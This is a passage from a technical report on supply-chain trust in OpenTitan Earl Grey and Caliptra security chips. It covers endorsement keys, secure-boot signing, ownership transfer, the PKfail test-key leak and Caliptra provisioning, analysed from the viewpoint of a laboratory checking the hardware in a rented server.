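A laboratory that checks the device identifier instead of the key gets much less protection. The employees could choose a chip they expect to go into a particular data center, get a second certificate with that chip's identifier, and let the real chip ship as usual. The registry's operator could detect this, but only by looking for duplicate identifiers, and only if the false certificate reaches the registry.

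### Other ways to get a certificate that shouldn't exist

| Failure | Who could cause it | Result | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overproduction | Foundry, OSAT | Working chips that the vendor didn't order | Identifiers missing from the vendor's list |
| Endorsement of a rejected chip | OSAT | A real chip with a fault, such as an insensitive attack sensor | Test records that list the chip as failed |
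| Endorsement of an emulated chip | Anyone with a wafer secret and access to the OSAT's tester | Software or an FPGA with a genuine certificate | More certificates than delivered chips |
| Misuse of the appliance | Its administrator, or an intruder | False certificates for as long as the access lasts | The HSM's log of signatures |
| Theft of the endorsement key | Someone who copies a backup or defeats the HSM | Unlimited false certificates, made anywhere | Certificates missing from the registry |

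Overproduction mostly harms the vendor. An extra chip that behaves like the others is no more dangerous to the laboratory, unless somebody has skipped the tests or wants spare chips to practice attacks on. In OpenTitan's specification, the cloud service sends device identifiers to the appliance before personalization, and the vendor could use them as a list of chips allowed to receive certificates. But collecting the identifiers at wafer test is optional, and without them the vendor would need another way to know how many chips to expect.

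The easiest way to check for emulated chips is to compare the number of certificates signed with the number of working chips delivered. If the HSM has signed 100,000 certificates and the OSAT delivers 99,998 working chips, two certificates need an explanation. Some differences will have harmless causes, because chips break after personalization and operators repeat interrupted runs. But an OSAT can also hide a false certificate by reporting a broken chip, so the vendor should ask for the remains of every chip that failed after receiving a certificate.

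Someone who misuses the appliance can bypass the wafer secret. The provisioning module receives the HSM's access codes through its server's environment settings, and anyone who controls the server could use those codes to request signatures directly. The HSM would then sign a certificate for a laptop just as it would for a chip. To prevent this, OpenTitan's specification requires secure boot and signed applications on the appliance. An administrator who can sign those applications or turn the protection off could still get around it.

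Richardson explains why theft of the key is worse than misuse. The authority can respond to misuse by revoking the false certificates, and it can keep its key. But it can't know how many certificates a thief has made or will make, so it has to withdraw trust from the key, and every genuine chip with a certificate from that key also loses its endorsement. If the authority signs its revocation lists with the same key, a thief could also revoke genuine chips.

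Manufacturers usually reduce this risk by keeping a root key offline and using it to certify intermediate keys for daily work. Under OpenTitan's specification, the appliance signs with an intermediate key. If Nuvoton uses a separate one for each factory and production period, the theft of one key would affect fewer chips. With a single key, revoking it would affect every Earl Grey in use, and Nuvoton might hesitate to announce the revocation.

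The authority might also lose the key, for example in a fire. Existing certificates would remain genuine, but the authority could no longer issue new ones and might be unable to sign new revocation lists. Relying parties that insist on a current list would then reject good chips once the last list expired.

### Who holds Earl Grey's endorsement key

No public document seems to identify who holds this key. Nuvoton is the obvious candidate, because the Silicon Creator holds the key under OpenTitan's model and Google names Nuvoton as the manufacturer. But the Silicon Creator can be several companies, and the company that manufactures a chip doesn't have to run the certificate authority for it.

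Some of the project's documents would allow Google to issue the identity certificates for its own chips. OpenTitan's attestation specification allows either the Silicon Creator's or the Silicon Owner's authority to issue the Creator Identity certificate. The project's description of Earl Grey's code-signing keys also provides for owners "that act as effective Silicon Creators", which would suit a large customer that wants control of its own chips. Because the provisioning software has a separate configuration for each product variant, Google's chips could use one authority and those of Nuvoton's other customers could use another.

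OpenTitan's *Signing Guide* mentions a key in Google's cloud key service that signs code for validation chips. This shows that Google hosts some of the project's keys, but it is only weak evidence about endorsement.

Google could hold an offline root key and certify an intermediate key for Nuvoton's production line, or the other way round. Under the specification, the HSM that does the daily signing is on the factory floor, which may belong to the OSAT. The certificate could therefore name one organization while a second controls the root key and a third has access to the HSM.

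Anyone who can read the first certificate on a production chip, such as one in a Chromebook, can find the issuer's name. The other two answers have to come from Nuvoton or Google. The laboratory could ask which company controls the root key, where the HSMs are, how many certificates each intermediate key has signed and how many people must cooperate to create a new one. It may not get the last number, because Richardson advises companies to keep it confidential so that attackers don't know how many people they would have to coerce. An independent auditor could check the number and report only whether it is adequate.

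Who controls the endorsement key matters most to a laboratory that rents its server from Google. If Google controls the key as well as running the server, it can certify a key that isn't in any chip. The certificate would still protect the laboratory against outsiders and most individual Google employees, but not against Google itself.

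## Deciding who may sign code for an OpenTitan chip

A chip with a genuine certificate can still run malicious software, so the laboratory needs to know both who endorsed the chip's key and who can sign software that the chip will accept. On Earl Grey, the Silicon Creator and the Silicon Owner share the right to sign, and one owner can transfer the chip to another.

### Following a boot from one signer to the next

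When the chip starts, only the ROM can run. Flash has room for two copies of ROM_EXT, and the ROM tries the one with the higher security version first, according to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*. Each copy begins with a manifest, a header that contains the copy's signatures and the matching public keys. Attackers can put their own keys in a manifest, so the ROM accepts only keys that are also in the chip's fuses.

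OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* gives the hash that the signature must match:

```
digest = SHA256( usage constraints read from the chip | rest of the image )
```

The usage constraints can include the device identifier and the life-cycle state, so the Silicon Creator can sign a test version of ROM_EXT for a single chip. Any other chip has a different identifier, so its ROM calculates a different hash and rejects the signature.

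ROM_EXT checks the owner's bootloader, BL0, the same way but against the Silicon Owner's keys. Before starting BL0, it blocks access to the Silicon Creator's reserved flash pages and fuses until the next restart. The owner decides how BL0 checks the kernel and how the kernel checks applications.

| Stage | Signer | What a malicious signer could do | What the laboratory would see |
|---|---|---|---|
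| ROM | Nobody; its contents are in the masks | Whoever altered the masks could accept any ROM_EXT and falsify measurements | Probably nothing |
| ROM_EXT | Silicon Creator | Run any owner software and report false measurements of it | A new ROM_EXT measurement, if the chip enforces the immutable section |
| BL0 | Silicon Owner | Misuse the owner's keys and misreport the server's other firmware | A new BL0 measurement |
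| Kernel | Silicon Owner | Much the same as with BL0 | A new measurement only if BL0 takes one |

The immutable section of ROM_EXT runs first and uses the Creator Identity to certify the next key in the DICE chain. The rest of ROM_EXT, which can be updated, receives only that key. A malicious update could certify false measurements of BL0, but it couldn't hide its own measurement.

This protection depends on a fuse setting. In a development version of OpenTitan's *rom_ext.c*, ROM_EXT prints a notice and continues if the chip doesn't enforce the immutable section's hash. On such a chip, the Creator could presumably replace that section too, with code that uses the Creator Identity to certify any measurements. The laboratory should ask Nuvoton whether production chips have the setting turned on.

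The Silicon Creator's keys also authorize some of the factory's programs. If these include the personalization program, someone able to sign with those keys could authorize a malicious version that sends out each chip's root key as the chip generates it, and the chips would still receive genuine certificates.

### The keys in the fuses

An earlier version of the design stored the public keys in the ROM, so changing one required new masks. According to the *Earlgrey PROD M2* release notes, OpenTitan moved the keys to fuses while preparing the production chip. The same ROM can now serve several product variants with different keys.

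The fuses have four slots for ECDSA P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve signature, and four for SLH-DSA, a newer signature designed to resist quantum computers. They take up this much space:

```
ECDSA slot:    64-byte public key + 4-byte key type                     = 68 bytes
SLH-DSA slot:  32-byte public key + 4-byte key type + 4-byte settings   = 40 bytes

4 x 68  +  4 x 40  +  32-byte hash  =  272 + 160 + 32  =  464 bytes
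```

This is more than a fifth of the chip's 2 KiB of fuses. The earlier design allowed up to eight 3,072-bit RSA keys of 384 bytes each. Eight keys would have needed 3 KiB, more than the fuses can hold.

The factory locks the key slots after writing them. Without the lock, an attacker could change a public key by setting additional bits in it. The OpenTitan project considers such a write unlikely to succeed but locks the slots because the changed key might be weaker.

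Each key has a type that determines the life-cycle states in which the ROM accepts it:

| Key type | TEST_UNLOCKED | DEV | PROD and PROD_END | RMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Development | No | Yes | No | No |
| Production | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In all of OpenTitan's documents, a chip in PROD or PROD_END accepts only production keys, though the documents differ on some of the other entries. The first slot of each kind holds a test key, and the other three hold production or development keys.

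The "SKU owner" manages the keys in those three slots. A SKU (stock-keeping unit) here means a product variant. According to OpenTitan, the SKU owner may represent either the Silicon Creator or the Silicon Owner, so one customer could sign both ROM_EXT and BL0 for its own variant. Nuvoton may not sign ROM_EXT even though it made the chip, so the laboratory should ask who the SKU owner is.

The factory writes the keys while the chip is in a TEST_UNLOCKED state, which gives the operator of the test machine almost complete access. A dishonest operator could add a key and recalculate the hash, and the chip would accept that operator's ROM_EXT. The SKU owner could make this much easier to detect by publishing the correct 464 bytes, none of which are secret. A test program on a sample chip could then compare them with the contents of the fuses.

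### Revoking a stolen key

Another group of fuses records whether each slot is blank, provisioned or revoked. A slot can only move forward through these states, and the ROM accepts only provisioned keys. These fuses stay writable so that the SKU owner can revoke keys on chips already in use. ROM_EXT has to prevent the owner's software from writing to them, because malicious software could otherwise revoke every key and leave the chip unable to start.

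If someone steals the production key for one slot, the SKU owner can sign a new ROM_EXT with the key for another slot, and the new ROM_EXT can revoke the stolen key. If all three slots hold production keys, the SKU owner can do this twice and still have a working key.

Revocation protects only the chips that have installed the update. If the thief reaches a server first, they can use the stolen key to authorize a malicious ROM_EXT that never revokes any keys. According to OpenTitan, spare keys protect chips made after the theft becomes known but not those made earlier. That seems too pessimistic for an operator who installs the update quickly, but it is the right assumption about a chip an attacker may already have reached.

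### Requiring a classical and a post-quantum signature

A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate an ECDSA private key from the public key. No such computer existed when the security company zeroRISC published *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan*, but a server chip may stay in use for many years, and nobody can update its ROM. The security of SLH-DSA, formerly called SPHINCS+, depends only on the strength of hash functions, which are much less vulnerable to quantum computers.

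*Landing SPHINCS+ on OpenTitan*, also from zeroRISC, describes how the project added it. In early tests, checking a SPHINCS+ signature took about three times as long as checking an ECDSA signature, so the engineers made SPHINCS+ optional. The factory can turn it on with a fuse setting when making the chip, and the ROM then requires both signatures. The engineers didn't want to rely on SPHINCS+ alone because their code for it was new and might contain a mistake. They later reduced the time for a SPHINCS+ check to about 9.3 milliseconds.

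The ROM needs a particular 32-bit value to make flash executable, and it never stores that value where a disturbed instruction might pick it up. A valid classical signature produces a number A, and a valid SPHINCS+ signature produces a number B. The engineers chose these numbers and the codes for the fuse setting so that:

```
A xor "off" code          =  value that unlocks flash
A xor B xor "on" code     =  value that unlocks flash
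```

Xor compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If the setting is on and only the classical signature is valid, B is missing and the result is wrong. So an attacker who disturbs the chip's voltage can't get past the check by flipping a single yes-or-no bit.

If both signatures are required, someone who steals only the ECDSA key can't sign a ROM_EXT. Requiring both adds little protection if the SKU owner keeps the two keys in the same HSM, and none against a dishonest SKU owner.

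The post-quantum protection also seems to end at ROM_EXT. In the development version of *rom_ext.c*, ROM_EXT checks BL0 with ECDSA alone. Attestation on this generation of chip also uses elliptic-curve keys, so an attacker with a quantum computer could forge the endorsement without having to change the server's boot code. Google plans post-quantum attestation for the next generation.

Google says the shipping chip supports post-quantum secure boot, but the option may not be turned on in every chip, so the laboratory should ask about the fuse setting.

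### Finding the algorithms of the production chip

OpenTitan's documents name three different sets of algorithms, because some are older than the production chip and others already describe its successor.

| Document | ROM_EXT | Owner's bootloader | Probably applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version of the signature module's description | RSA-3072 | RSA-3072 | Engineering samples |
| General ownership specification | Not given | RSA-3072 | The earlier design |
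| Description of the fuse keys and draft transfer protocol | ECDSA P-256 and SLH-DSA | ECDSA P-256, with SLH-DSA as an alternative | Production chip |
| Current description of secure boot | ECDSA P-256 and ML-DSA-87 | ECDSA P-256, ML-DSA-87 or both | Earl Grey 2 |

OpenTitan's general specification, *Ownership Transfer*, still requires every new owner to create an RSA-3072 key for secure boot. OpenTitan's older *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* shows that this requirement dates from when all boot signatures used RSA. The datasheet for the production release lists SPHINCS+ secure boot, which fits the fuse layout. Google has announced a different post-quantum signature, ML-DSA, for the second generation.

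Engineering samples also use a different version of SPHINCS+ from production chips, so a signature made for one fails on the other. The samples use a draft of the algorithm, while the production design uses the final standard with a different hash function.

### Transferring a chip to a new owner

A Silicon Owner has several keys. In OpenTitan's draft transfer protocol, the owner key signs a configuration that lists the others. The unlock key authorizes giving up the chip, the activate key completes a transfer, and the application keys sign BL0. Because the keys are separate, an owner can keep the most powerful one offline and use the others on networked computers.

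If the current owner has chosen the buyer, the transfer works like this:

1. The current owner erases its secrets from the chip and signs an unlock command with its unlock key. The command includes the chip's identifier, the next owner's public key and a 64-bit random number from the chip.
2. The chip restarts, and ROM_EXT checks the command. It saves a hash of the next owner's key and picks a new random number, so nobody can use the same command again.
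3. The next owner writes its own configuration to a spare flash page and signs it with its owner key. ROM_EXT accepts the configuration only if the key matches the saved hash.
4. The next owner installs its BL0 in the unused half of the flash. If this software doesn't start, the chip falls back to the previous owner's.
5. Once the new software works, the next owner signs an activation command. ROM_EXT then locks the chip to the new owner and replaces the old configuration.

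The current owner can also unlock the chip for anyone. This is convenient for selling used equipment, but a thief who intercepts the chip on its way to the buyer can then claim it. Naming the buyer in the unlock command prevents that.

The departing owner shouldn't rely on the chip to erase old data. The draft lists erasing the previous owner's half of the flash as an effect of activation, but describes the command's erase option as "currently unimplemented".

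Someone with a stolen unlock key could take ownership of a chip, so the configuration includes an update mode that limits what the key can do. In Open mode, the key can unlock the chip for any new owner. In Self mode, it can only prepare the chip for a new configuration from the same owner. In NewVersion mode, the unlock key doesn't work, and the chip accepts only a newer configuration signed with the same owner key. SelfVersion combines Self and NewVersion. Data-center operators have little reason to keep chips in Open mode while the chips are in use.

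Owners must also guard against old software they signed before finding it vulnerable. ROM_EXT does not boot any BL0 below a minimum security version. Running software can raise this minimum, but no higher than the version of a valid image already on the chip. Without this limit, a malicious program could raise it so high that nothing would start. A new configuration signed with the owner key can reset the minimum, so someone who steals that key can bring vulnerable software back.

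### The new Owner Identity

During a transfer, ROM_EXT replaces the owner secret, a random value stored on the chip. OpenTitan's *ownership_key.h* also keeps a running hash of all the previous owners' keys. Leaving out the intermediate steps, the owner's identity key depends on:

```
OwnerKey = KDF( CreatorRootKey, owner secret, ROM_EXT, BL0, owner configuration )
```

The new owner therefore gets a different identity, even if it installs the same BL0. It also can't decrypt data the previous owner sealed, meaning encrypted with keys available only to that owner's software on that chip. The Creator Identity stays the same, so the laboratory can still recognize the chip.

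A chip between owners needs more care. Under OpenTitan's general specification, its attestation shows that it is unlocked, and ROM_EXT disables the key manager before starting the next stage. The published *rom_ext.c* instead spoils the input for the sealing keys but still creates an attestation key and a certificate for BL0. The laboratory should find out how an unlocked production chip appears in a report, and reject any owner configuration it doesn't recognize.

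### Who approves the next owner

OpenTitan's general specification has three modes:

| Mode | Who approves the new owner | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator endorses | Silicon Creator, after the current owner unlocks the chip | A reseller can assign chips without contacting the previous owner | Anyone who steals the Creator's endorsement key can claim unlocked chips |
| Current owner endorses | Current owner | The owner doesn't need the Creator's help | An owner who loses its keys can't transfer the chip |
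| Fixed owner | Nobody | There is no transfer procedure to attack | The chip can't change hands |

In the fixed mode, ROM_EXT contains the owner's public keys. If one of the owner's private keys leaks, the owner needs a new ROM_EXT from the Creator to replace that key. An owner who can transfer the chip can replace keys without the Creator's help.

The fixed mode would suit the laboratory's server if the operator never intends to resell the chip. But Self mode is probably more practical, because it already blocks most unwanted transfers and lets the operator change its own keys.

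### What the Silicon Creator can still do

Under the general specification, the Silicon Creator can endorse a new owner but can't unlock a chip that already has one. If an owner sends a chip back for resale without unlocking it, the Creator shouldn't be able to assign it to anyone else.

The published code conflicts with this. The Creator has a recovery key for chips whose owner configurations have become unreadable. In OpenTitan's *ownership_unlock.c*, ROM_EXT also accepts this key to unlock a normal, owned chip in Open mode. Tests in *ownership_unlock_unittest.cc* check for the same behavior. According to a comment, the project still has to add a way to control this. Production chips may run different code, but until Nuvoton confirms that they do, an owner should assume that the Creator can unlock chips in Open mode. In the other modes, the published code rejects the recovery key as long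 as the chip has a valid owner.

Even a strict rule against unlocking would have limited value, because ROM_EXT enforces it and the Creator, who signs ROM_EXT, could sign a version that ignores it. OpenTitan's *ownership.c* has a place for Creator-signed code to install an owner configuration at startup, although a comment describes it as a temporary measure for development. Someone would still have to install the malicious ROM_EXT on the chip, and its measurement should reveal it if the chip enforces the immutable section.

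Google says ownership transfer "helps to move away from co-signing" and gives owners full control of their update schedule. Under co-signing, a chip runs an owner's software only if another party, such as the chip's maker, has signed it too, so the owner has to wait for that party before every release. Caliptra requires two signatures of this kind on its firmware.

Google is right about the owner's own software, since an owner of an OpenTitan chip can write, sign and install a new BL0 without asking Nuvoton. But the chip runs the Creator's code before the owner's at every start. If ROM_EXT has a security flaw, the owner has to wait for the Creator to sign a fix. OpenTitan's description of secure boot is more careful, since it says a new owner still has to trust the Creator but not the previous owners.

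Moving away from co-signing also removes a safeguard for the laboratory. With co-signing, a data-center operator that wanted to run a malicious bootloader would need the maker's signature as well as its own. On an OpenTitan chip, the operator's signature is enough, so someone independent of the operator should review every BL0 version on the laboratory's list of acceptable measurements.

### How a signing team works

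OpenTitan's signing guide describes a procedure that keeps private keys away from the computers that build the software. Engineers build the image, add the manifest and public key, and calculate a 32-byte hash. They take the hash to a secure facility, where the team holds a signing ceremony and an HSM signs it. The engineers bring back a detached signature, which is a separate file, and attach it to the image.

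This protects the key well, but the people at the ceremony can't tell from a 32-byte hash what they are signing. If someone altered the image before the engineers hashed it, the HSM will sign the altered version. A second team can prevent this by building the image independently from the reviewed source and comparing hashes before the ceremony.

OpenTitan suggests that owners keep the owner key in an offline HSM that takes several people to operate. The activate key can be kept in an online system, because the owner may need it for many chips.

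Developers also need keys for everyday use. For engineering samples, the signing guide puts test and development keys on NitroKeys, which are small USB security devices. The test keys in its demonstration are public, so anyone can sign with them. This is harmless as long as no production chip accepts those keys.

The fuses enforce this separation for ROM_EXT, since a chip in PROD rejects keys of the test type. This check works only if the factory labels the keys correctly. If someone copies a public test key into a slot labeled "production", the ROM will accept it.

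The owner's application keys don't have even that protection. The owner can label them as production, development or test, but OpenTitan notes that these labels have no connection to the chip's life-cycle state. A chip in PROD will run software signed with an owner's test key if that key is in the configuration. The label does change which keys the software receives, so test-signed software can't decrypt data sealed by production software. An owner should remove test keys from the configuration before putting a chip into service.

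### How test keys reached shipped products

*PKfail* (2024), a study of Secure Boot on PCs and servers by the firmware security company Binarly, shows what happens when companies forget to replace test keys. Whoever holds the private half of the Platform Key, the top key in Secure Boot, can decide which boot software the machine accepts.

American Megatrends International (AMI) supplies basic firmware that other companies adapt for their products. It included test Platform Keys in its reference code and apparently expected its customers to replace them. Many companies shipped products with the test keys, even though the certificates were named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK".

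One of the private keys then leaked. Somebody, apparently an employee of a company that develops firmware for device makers, published source code on GitHub that included the key in an encrypted file with a four-character password. The repository stayed online for at least four months before its author removed it. Binarly was the first to report that it contained a Platform Key.

Binarly searched tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade or so and found untrusted keys in more than 10% of them. The 22 different keys appeared in almost 850 devices from makers including Dell, HP, Lenovo and Supermicro. The affected images dated from May 2012 to June 2024. The same key protected both gaming laptops and server motherboards.

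Someone with the leaked private key and administrator access to an affected machine can use standard tools to add their own key to its list of trusted signers. Their malicious code then runs before the operating system, and Secure Boot reports no problem.

The industry had known about these test keys since 2016. In 2019, a Linux firmware update service began searching images for the words "DO NOT TRUST" and "DO NOT SHIP", but the search missed keys stored in compressed form. Binarly (2024) reported that 791 of 10,095 images submitted to its free scanner, or about 8%, contained an untrusted key. The affected devices included medical equipment, cash machines and voting machines.

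This happened because each company assumed that another would replace the key, and hardly anyone checked the finished product. OpenTitan's supply chain also splits responsibility for keys. The project publishes reference code and test keys, a SKU owner is supposed to supply real keys, and a factory writes them into the chips.

A mistake would also be harder to fix on an OpenTitan chip than on a PC. Owners of affected PCs can replace the Platform Key, and CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to security flaws, points them to a tool for doing so. Binarly's *BRLY-2024-005* (2024) also advises them to assume that the machine is compromised and to check its lists of trusted and forbidden software. On an OpenTitan chip, the factory has locked the key slots, so the SKU owner could revoke a test key only if another slot held a good one. If the factory had put test keys in all the production slots,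 nobody could repair the chip.

Checking for test keys is easy because OpenTitan publishes them. The manifest of every ROM_EXT image contains the public keys that match its signatures, and the project's tool can display them. Anyone who has a production image can compare its keys with the published test keys in a few minutes. This check covers only the keys that signed that image, so the SKU owner should check the remaining key slots on finished chips before they leave the factory.

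## Provisioning Caliptra and signing its firmware inside a vendor's chip

On Earl Grey, OpenTitan's own logic controls the fuses, resets and test access. Caliptra is a small block inside a larger processor or accelerator, and the chip vendor designs much of what surrounds it. Caliptra will sign false information if the vendor's logic supplies it.

In Caliptra's original form, the host chip reports its state in three bits. Two give the life-cycle state, and the third shows whether debugging is locked. CHIPS Alliance requires the host chip to signal when it enters a debug state, so that Caliptra can erase its secrets. If a design mistake held the third bit at "locked", someone could read an accelerator's memory through its debug port while Caliptra still reported the chip as locked.

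### The core and the subsystem

Version 1 of Caliptra was only what the project now calls the core, a small processor with cryptographic hardware and protected key storage. The version 2 specification of July 2025 added the subsystem, which combines the core with published controllers for the fuses and life-cycle states. The subsystem also includes a second processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), which runs the vendor's own startup firmware. Vendors can still use the core alone, in passive mode.

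| Task | Core alone | Subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the secret fuses | Vendor's logic copies them into Caliptra | Caliptra's hardware reads them |
| Supplying other fuse settings | Vendor's logic | MCU's ROM |
| Controlling the life-cycle state | Vendor's logic | Published controller |
| Loading Caliptra's firmware | Host chip's ROM | Caliptra's ROM, from a stream sent by the server board |
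| Starting the host chip's firmware | Host chip, which sends Caliptra a hash | MCU firmware starts only after Caliptra approves it |

*Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023), a review of version 1 for NCC Group, identified a weakness in passive mode. Caliptra can't verifiably measure the code that supplies its firmware, so the chain of measurements begins with that code rather than with Caliptra. On a chip that uses this mode, the laboratory has to trust the vendor's ROM as much as Caliptra's.

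The subsystem reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Caliptra fetches its own firmware, and the MCU can't access the memory that holds its next program until Caliptra has checked that program. But the MCU's ROM runs from the start and copies the non-secret fuse values into Caliptra. If it copied the wrong hash for the vendor's signing keys, Caliptra would accept firmware signed with the wrong keys. The laboratory could detect this, because one of Caliptra's certificates covers that hash.

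### From Raw to Prod

The subsystem's life-cycle states closely resemble OpenTitan's, except that Manuf, the state in which the chip gets its identity, replaces DEV. The table combines the access rules and the reference fuse map in CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide.

| State | Debugging of Caliptra | What the factory or owner writes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Closed | Nothing |
| TestUnlocked 0–7 | Open | Life-cycle tokens, 16 bytes each; digest of the manufacturing debug token, 64 bytes |
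| TestLocked 0–7 | Closed | Nothing |
| Manuf | Closed until somebody presents the debug token | UDS seed, 64 bytes; hashes of the vendor's signing keys and of the debug keys, 48 bytes each; certificate details, 96 bytes |
| Prod | Closed until somebody presents a signed authorization | Vendor's own secrets; later, the owner's field entropy, key revocations and version counters |
| ProdEnd | Closed | Field updates as in Prod |
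| RMA | Open | Nothing in the normal sequence |
| Scrap | Closed | The chip erases its secret fuses |

The guide's text describes debug access as open again in Manuf, but its access table shows Caliptra's own debug ports closed. The same table in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a slide deck by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, also shows them closed. The vendor can leave the host chip's general debug port open in Manuf, so the laboratory should ask whether anyone could use that port to reach the UDS fuses.

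The guide also describes ProdEnd as a state for chips that are no longer in service, but its provisioning sequence delivers working chips in either Prod or ProdEnd. Trippel and colleagues treat both as functional states. A buyer who asks for ProdEnd should confirm what the vendor means by it.

A test machine takes the chip through these steps:

1. It moves the chip from Raw to TestUnlocked0 and tests the circuits.
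2. It writes the tokens for later state changes and runs further tests.
3. It moves the chip to Manuf, which closes debug and scan access to the subsystem.
4. It writes the key hashes and tells Caliptra to create the UDS seed.
5. It asks Caliptra for a certificate request, reads it out and forwards it to an HSM.
6. The HSM checks the request and signs the IDevID certificate.
7. The machine moves the chip to Prod or ProdEnd.

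In step 4, the machine only sets a request bit. According to CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification, Caliptra's ROM then confirms that the chip is in the Manuf state, draws a 512-bit seed from the internal random number generator, writes it to the fuses and locks them. The operator never handles the seed. The vendor may instead generate the seed in an HSM and send it to the chip, as vendors did with version 1, but then a copy has existed outside the chip.

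At each cold start, the ROM derives two key pairs from the UDS, which is the decrypted seed. One is for elliptic-curve signatures (ECC) and the other for the post-quantum algorithm ML-DSA:

```
IDevID secret     = KDF( UDS, "idevid_cdi" )
ECC key pair      from  KDF( IDevID secret, "idevid_ecc_key" )
ML-DSA key pair   from  KDF( IDevID secret, "idevid_mldsa_key" )
```

The quoted labels are fixed and public, so anyone who steals the UDS can compute both IDevID private keys. On an OpenTitan chip, they would also need the secret in flash.

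### How the HSM recognizes a genuine request

The certificate request contains the new public key and a signature made with the matching private key. The signature proves that the sender has the private key, but a laptop could do the same with its own key. The ROM therefore adds an HMAC, a message authentication code built from a hash function, using what the ROM specification calls a vendor secret. The HSM needs the same secret to check the code. If an operator replaces the request with one from a laptop, the check fails and the HSM does not sign.

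CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that version 1.0 had no such protection. Someone between the chip and the certificate authority could submit their own request, and each vendor had to find its own defense. The laboratory should therefore ask which version is in the server's chips and, if it is version 1, how the vendor authenticated the requests.

The ROM specification doesn't define where the vendor secret comes from or whether each chip has its own. If every chip in a product line shares the secret, an attacker could extract it by taking one chip apart, then authenticate any number of false requests. The attacker would still need access to the HSM, for example through a factory employee. If each chip has a different secret, taking one apart would let the attacker obtain false certificates only in that chip's name, and the HSM could reject a second signing request for that chip.

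Even without forging a request, a test machine that supplies the seeds could give two chips identical keys by writing the same seed into both. The authority would notice only if it compared each new public key with all the earlier ones.

CHIPS Alliance states at the start of its provisioning guide that vendors don't have to follow any of it to use the Caliptra trademark. A vendor could let an outside company choose the seeds, never check an HMAC, and still sell the chip under the Caliptra name. Buyers therefore still need to ask how the factory provisioned the chip, even if it passed the trademark audit. The reference software for the procedure was still under development when the project wrote the guide, so vendors that started production before it was ready probably wrote their own.

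### The cost of post-quantum identity

The authority signs two IDevID certificates for each chip with version 2. An ECC signature takes up 96 bytes and an ML-DSA signature 4,627 bytes, about 48 times as much. The public keys are larger too:

```
ECC:       96-byte key  +    96-byte signature  =    192 bytes
ML-DSA:  2,592-byte key + 4,627-byte signature  =  7,219 bytes
```

A chain of four certificates, for the IDevID, the LDevID described below and Caliptra's two stages of firmware, needs at least 768 bytes with ECC and 28,876 bytes with ML-DSA. For a server with eight accelerators, the ML-DSA chains total about 231 kilobytes, a negligible amount for the laboratory's network.

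Storing the signature on the chip is harder. CHIPS Alliance's main specification recommends keeping the IDevID certificate's signature in fuses and rebuilding the rest of the certificate from a template. That is reasonable for a 96-byte signature, but an ML-DSA signature would need more than twice the total fuse memory of an Earl Grey chip. The provisioning guide suggests keeping the signatures in the host chip's other permanent memory or in an online service. This memory doesn't have to be secure, because an altered signature would fail verification. But if the only copy is in an online service, the laboratory can't check new chips while the service is down.

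An attacker with a quantum computer could forge the ECC chain, so the larger certificate helps only if the laboratory rejects any report without a valid ML-DSA chain. Even then, it does not protect against theft at the factory, because both private keys come from the same UDS.

### Who writes the secret and who endorses the key

Trippel and colleagues, who work at Google and Microsoft, describe three arrangements.

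| | Vendor and owner are the same | Vendor builds for a particular owner | Vendor sells openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the UDS | Owner | Vendor | Vendor |
| Who collects the request | Owner's test equipment | Vendor's test equipment, which sends it securely to the owner | Vendor's test equipment |
| Who endorses the key | Owner, immediately or later from a secure database | Owner, when the chips arrive | Vendor |
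| How the chip ships | As the owner decides | With a UDS but no IDevID certificate | Complete except for field entropy |

The first arrangement suits a cloud company that designs its own accelerators. The company controls every step, so it has fewer outsiders to worry about. But a laboratory that rents a server from the company has no independent endorsement of the chip.

When a vendor builds chips for a particular owner, the two can check each other to some extent. A dishonest vendor employee could add a certificate request made on a laptop to the list sent to the owner. The owner can catch this by asking each arriving chip for a fresh signed report and endorsing only the keys that appear in those reports, so that a request with no matching chip never gets a certificate. This check wouldn't reveal whether the vendor had kept a copy of a real chip's UDS.

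Open sale is probably the best arrangement for a laboratory that distrusts the data center's operator, since the operator has no part in the endorsement. But the vendor writes the secret, collects the request and signs the certificate, so nobody outside the company could notice fraud within it.

The laboratory could get more protection by requiring two certificates for the same key. CHIPS Alliance allows both the vendor's and the owner's certificate authorities to endorse the IDevID. An attacker passing off a laptop as a chip would then need false signatures from both companies. A second certificate wouldn't help if the attacker had stolen the UDS of a real chip that both companies had endorsed.

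### Field entropy and the LDevID

Caliptra's answer to a stolen UDS is field entropy, a second secret that the owner writes into the fuses after the chip arrives. The ROM combines it with the IDevID secret to produce a local device identity (LDevID):

```
LDevID secret = HMAC( HMAC( IDevID secret, "ldevid_cdi" ), field entropy )
```

The specification recommends that the host chip mix a value from the owner with a random number generated on the chip, so an attacker would have to predict both. At the next cold start, the chip derives its new LDevID and signs a certificate for it with the IDevID private key. The LDevID then signs the certificate for Caliptra's firmware.

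Suppose a factory employee recorded a chip's UDS a year before the operator installed the chip. The employee can calculate the IDevID private key but not the LDevID private key, because the field entropy didn't exist when the UDS was recorded. But the employee can still create a different LDevID on a laptop and certify it with the stolen IDevID key. Anyone who checks only the certificate chain can't tell the false identity from the real one.

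The owner therefore has to record each chip's LDevID public key when installing the chip, and afterwards reject any other LDevID for it, even one with a valid IDevID signature. CHIPS Alliance asks owners to do the recording in a "clean room environment" and to protect the process against remote attackers. If the employee's laptop could respond in the chip's place during this step, the owner would record the wrong key.

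This protects against copies made before installation, but not if somebody reads the fuses afterwards, for example while the chip is away for repair. The original endorsement still matters because, when the device is first registered, it is the main evidence that the chip is genuine. The project runs no revocation service for LDevID certificates, so an owner has to maintain a list of acceptable ones or withdraw trust from an authority higher in the chain.

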